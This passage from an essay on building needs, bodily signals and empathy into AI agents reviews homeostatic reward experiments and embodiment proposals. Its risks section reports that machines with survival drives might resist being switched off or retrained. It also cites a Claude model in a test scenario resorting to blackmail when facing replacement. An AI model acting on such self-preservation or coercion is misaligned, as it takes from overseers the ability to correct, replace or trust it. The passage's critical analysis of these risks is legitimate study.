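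If an agent counts present and future rewards equally, the intermediate drives cancel out, and its total reward is just the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that nearly starves along the way then does as well as one that eats regularly, if both finish equally full. Keramati and Gutkin prove that making later rewards count for less solves this problem. Collecting the most reward is then the same as staying as close as possible to the set points, with early deviations counting for more than later ones.

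Such an agent can also learn to act before anything is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days, this drop in temperature gradually disappeared because the animals learned to warm up at the signal. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response. A need can therefore produce a warning before harm as well as a reaction to it, although the warning can be wrong when circumstances change.

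### When does it pay to give something away?

An agent rewarded only for meeting its own needs has no reason to help another unless it also benefits. Designers can change this by adding part of the other agent's drive to its own. Whether the agent then helps depends on both the shape of the drive and how much the other's need counts.

Suppose two agents each need an energy level of 100. One has 80 and the other has 30. The first can give the second 10 units, and it counts the other's relief at half the value of its own. If the drive is simply the distance from 100, the giver's distance rises from 20 to 30 and the receiver's falls from 70 to 60. The giver's net reward is

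$$(20-30)+\tfrac12(70-60)=-10+5=-5$$

It keeps the energy. If the drive is the square of the distance, the calculation becomes

$$(20^2-30^2)+\tfrac12(70^2-60^2)=-500+650=+150$$

The agent now gives, because squaring makes each unit matter more to an agent further from its set point. The receiver's relief therefore outweighs the giver's loss, even when counted at half value. A second gift of 10 would bring the giver a reward of −150, so it stops after one.

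This resembles a moral judgement that the needier agent should have more, but the agent hasn't made one. Its designers chose the weight of one half and the squared distance. With a weight of one third, the first gift would also have been a loss, at about −67.

### Agents that share each other's hunger

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) made an influential proposal for machines with needs. They argue that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as an overarching goal of its own, as living things do. They suggest building such machines with soft robotics, which uses flexible materials inspired by living bodies. They predict that these machines would work better in varied surroundings and have equivalents to feeling. In a passage quoted by Nerdist, they add that robots might benefit from acting as if they had feelings even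 if they never had inner experience in the human sense. The prediction about better performance could be right even if such a machine felt nothing.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) later tested whether having needs leads simulated agents to help others. They based the experiment on a study in which capuchin monkeys passed food to a neighbour through a mesh. In the simplest version, one agent controls all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to a partner. Both agents run low on energy at random, and a run ends early if either stays low for ten steps. The researchers varied whether the agent could observe its partner's energy, and whether half the partner's drive was added to its own.

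| Condition | Observes the partner's energy? | Shares the partner's drive? | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | To keep nearly all the food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | To keep nearly all the food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To pass food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Both | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the partner was low |

Only agents that shared their partner's drive kept both themselves and their partner alive for long. This held both in a small grid, where the agent had to carry food to a trapped partner, and in an open field, where both agents could move and either could have an accident and need rescuing.

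The agent with cognitive empathy knew about another's need but didn't help, like the second brother, who knows that the plan for the car is wrong and signs the papers anyway. Yoshida and Man show in advance that, in the food-sharing game, an agent with only its own needs always does best by eating. The experiment confirms only that the agents learned what their rewards favoured, so it can't show whether people or more complex machines need affective empathy in order to help.

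Yoshida and Man also tested whether an agent could learn to recognise another's need. Animals can't inspect each other's energy levels but can observe expressions, so the researchers gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that changed with its energy in the same way for both agents. The agent learned to infer its own energy from its expression, then applied the same method to its partner. In the grid, agents with both kinds of empathy, which could interpret the partner's expression and shared its drive, kept the pair alive for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average. Agents that could interpret the expression but didn't share the drive managed about 350.

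This is a simple form of understanding others by analogy with oneself. It depends on both agents expressing need in the same way, and people differ in how they express it. The patients born without pain could judge injuries from a description but underestimated them when the victim showed no sign of hurt. An agent that learned only from its own expressions could likewise misread a person who suffers quietly. It could also be rewarded for changing the expression without meeting the need, for example by persuading someone in pain to smile.

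In a University of Bath master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for a similar link between self and other inside small neural networks. Wyrick trained them on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad, with loss of energy standing in for distress. When the networks were neither too large nor too small and the game linked the players' interests, some internal patterns responded both to a network's own distress and to its partner's. Wyrick suggests that such patterns could support ethical behaviour, but warns that people who share another's distress often favour their own group, or try to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping.

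### Bodies and self-monitoring

The agents in these experiments had one or two internal variables and operated in tiny simulated worlds. Kadambi and colleagues suggest extending the idea to the models behind chatbots by adding internal variables for energy, heat and arousal that change over time and affect the model's rewards. A model would also need feedback connections that let it monitor and adjust these variables. For external embodiment, they recommend training in simulated or physical environments, with information from a robot's joints and pressure sensors.

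Kadambi and colleagues base part of their case on perception. They showed models a handful of dots placed at the joints of a human figure, which even newborn babies can recognise. Gemini 2.0 described it as a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but failed when they turned the picture by 20 degrees. This is evidence that the models of 2025 had trouble recognising bodies in unusual pictures, but not that hunger or fatigue would help. Kadambi and colleagues accept that more training and better designs will probably improve performance on such tasks.

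UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* reports the research team's safety argument that people's bodies hold them back when they are exhausted or unsure. Marco Iacoboni, one of the researchers, says a system without internal strain has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident mistakes or resist manipulation. But developers can penalise overconfident answers in training without giving the model anything like fatigue. Internal strain could also make a model less careful, as when a tired person agrees to something just to end the conversation.

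The team's proposed signals include uncertainty, confidence and the amount of processing a model is doing, so they needn't copy human biology. This makes the proposal easier to carry out, but harder to explain what is bodily about the signals. For example, a weather forecaster can report how sure she is that it will rain tomorrow without having any bodily feeling about it.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, argues that a signal's function matters more than where it comes from. A robot's battery level is interoceptive only if it indicates how close the robot is to failing, changes what the robot does, and forms part of a system that keeps the robot within safe limits. A gauge that only displays the level doesn't qualify. The framework's three parts are correcting present problems, anticipating future ones, and exploring the environment to find out more. Candia-Rivera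 calls anticipation an artificial gut feeling, but doesn't claim that such a machine would experience anything.

The review gives four requirements that researchers could measure. A machine must estimate its own internal state accurately, keep it within limits when something disturbs it, become more or less cautious as its uncertainty changes, and adjust its goals when its internal state deteriorates. One way to include the internal state in training is to subtract a cost from the reward for the task:

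$$r_t=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda c_H$$

The penalty, $c_H$, rises as the internal variables leave their preferred range. Candia-Rivera says this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal damage, but subtracting a penalty from the task reward doesn't guarantee that. If the task is worth 10 points and the penalty for the damage is 6, the machine still gains 4 points by damaging itself. Designers would need a penalty that grows very large near the limit, or a rule that no reward can override.

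Another option is to let the internal state affect how much a machine experiments. Suppose a robot expects one action to be worth 2 points and another to be worth 1. In the review's formula, a setting called the temperature determines how often the robot chooses the better action. It does so about 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.25, 73 per cent at 1 and 56 per cent at 4. Candia-Rivera notes that a low battery could reasonably lower the temperature, so that the robot takes fewer risks, or raise it, so that the robot searches more widely for a charger. Even when a robot has a bodily signal, designers or further learning must therefore determine how it responds.

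The frameworks from Kadambi and colleagues and from Candia-Rivera are proposals. The supporting experiments used simpler agents, and none of those described here tested whether internal variables improve moral judgement. The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Damasio co-wrote both Kadambi and colleagues' paper and the 2019 proposal, and the food-sharing paper lists Man's affiliation as a company called Feeling Machines.

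### Does concern for oneself become concern for others?

Yoshida and Man built concern for the partner into the reward. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that concern could develop without being built into the reward. They begin with two facts about living things: the world can damage their bodies, and they can die. To stay alive for long in an unpredictable world, living things need to keep many options open.

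Researchers call this range of options "empowerment" and measure it by how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about eight different outcomes has three bits of empowerment ($\log_2 8=3$), while a dead agent has none because it can't affect what happens next.

Other agents can increase or reduce these options. Two people can move a fallen tree that neither could move alone, but only if both are healthy. Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that an agent that plans far ahead will often protect others' ability to act, because its own future depends on theirs. They also think the boundary of the self may shift. If an agent treats whatever it can predict and coordinate with as part of itself, it may come to include a reliable partner and look after that partner as it does itself.

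The argument gives a good reason to expect cooperation among agents that need one another, but much less reason to expect them to protect anyone who has nothing to offer. The mother in hospital with failing eyesight can do little to increase her children's options, and selling her car might increase them. A powerful machine that could manage without people would have even less reason to care about them. Christov-Moore and colleagues recognise that agents can gain in the short term by restricting others, but think this often fails in the long run. That claim allows for exceptions, which could include the cases in which people most need protection.

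Concern that spreads in this way could also favour familiar people, just as interaction discomfort leads humans to do. A machine that extended its concern to the people it could most easily predict might do less for someone who spoke an unfamiliar dialect.

Yoshida and Man's open-field experiment is a limited test of an argument about long-term interests. Either agent might have an accident and need its partner, so both could have gained from a habit of mutual rescue, but they learned to help only when they shared each other's drive. However, a reward 100 steps away counted for only 37 per cent of an immediate one, and each agent could expect an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so the prospect of being rescued was worth almost nothing when an agent had to decide whether to help. A better experiment would vary how far ahead the agents look and how much they depend on each other, without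 building in any concern for the partner.

Even real concern for another's distress is different from moral judgement. The siblings plan to lie partly to avoid a quarrel, and their mother will be calmer if the lie works than if they tell her the truth. A machine that tried only to reduce everyone's distress might therefore approve of the plan. The younger sister objected because the lie took a decision away from their mother, which would be wrong even if she never found out. Empowerment handles this case better, since the lie removes one of the mother's options. But a machine would also have to value her options for her own sake, which again raises the question of where its concern for her comes from.

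### The costs of supplying a signal

Bodily data could bring prejudice into a model. If a delivery robot learned from pedestrians' pulses which situations to avoid, it might learn to keep away from Black men, as the woman in Yancy's elevator did. Ratings contain prejudice too, but a rater who notices such a reaction can decide not to act on it, while a sensor would record it anyway.

Developers could discard a bodily reaction that the person disowns, much as Gherman and Zander discarded brain responses when people's answers didn't match the expected ones. This would remove some prejudice, but it would also remove the younger sister's tight stomach, because she agreed with each step of the plan at the time. Developers would do better to ask people again the next day, when they have had time to work out what the reaction was about. Even then, a reaction that a whole community shares and approves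 of would stay in the data.

Giving a machine a need to survive creates a different risk. If its reward falls when its energy runs out or its options shrink, it may try to avoid being switched off or retrained. A care robot might also recharge itself when a patient needs help. Man and Damasio expect machines with proper motivation to behave better, but the version of Claude that played Alex turned to blackmail when it faced replacement, even though it had no bodily need to survive. Developers could reduce the risk by tying reward to other variables. A penalty for uncertainty, for instance, might make a machine stop and ask a question without giving it a reason to resist being switched off. But the machine might also learn to avoid difficult questions or become certain too quickly.

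A machine with needs might also suffer when they go unmet. In *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering*, Umbrello and Sorgner (2019) argue that a sufficiently advanced AI with a body might suffer even without being conscious. They draw on the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles's account of cognition that interprets information and guides choices outside awareness. Many people would say that nothing can suffer unless it feels something, and on that view a machine that feels nothing could at most have damaged or frustrated functions. Even so, the closer researchers come to building equivalents to feeling, the more reason they have to worry that the machine might suffer.

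The usual way of training such machines makes the problem worse. In the open field, Yoshida and Man's agents trained for 20 million steps, and a run ended whenever either agent's energy fell too low. These small networks probably didn't suffer, but if a later machine could, training it the same way might mean letting it starve thousands of times. Before training began, developers would therefore need to consider whether the machine could suffer, and they might prefer signals that don't depend on pain or the threat of death.

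People who supply bodily data also risk losing privacy. McDuff and Kapoor note that a pulse can be measured without touching the person, which makes it easy to collect from many people. That would also make it easy to collect without their knowledge. Gherman and Zander's brain recording needs a cap, which people would know they were wearing, but it captures reactions they don't choose to give. If the method worked, it could reveal what someone thought about immigration or homosexuality, even if they had pressed the key for "unsure". In a country that persecutes gay people, as in the video about Uganda, such a record could put someone in danger.
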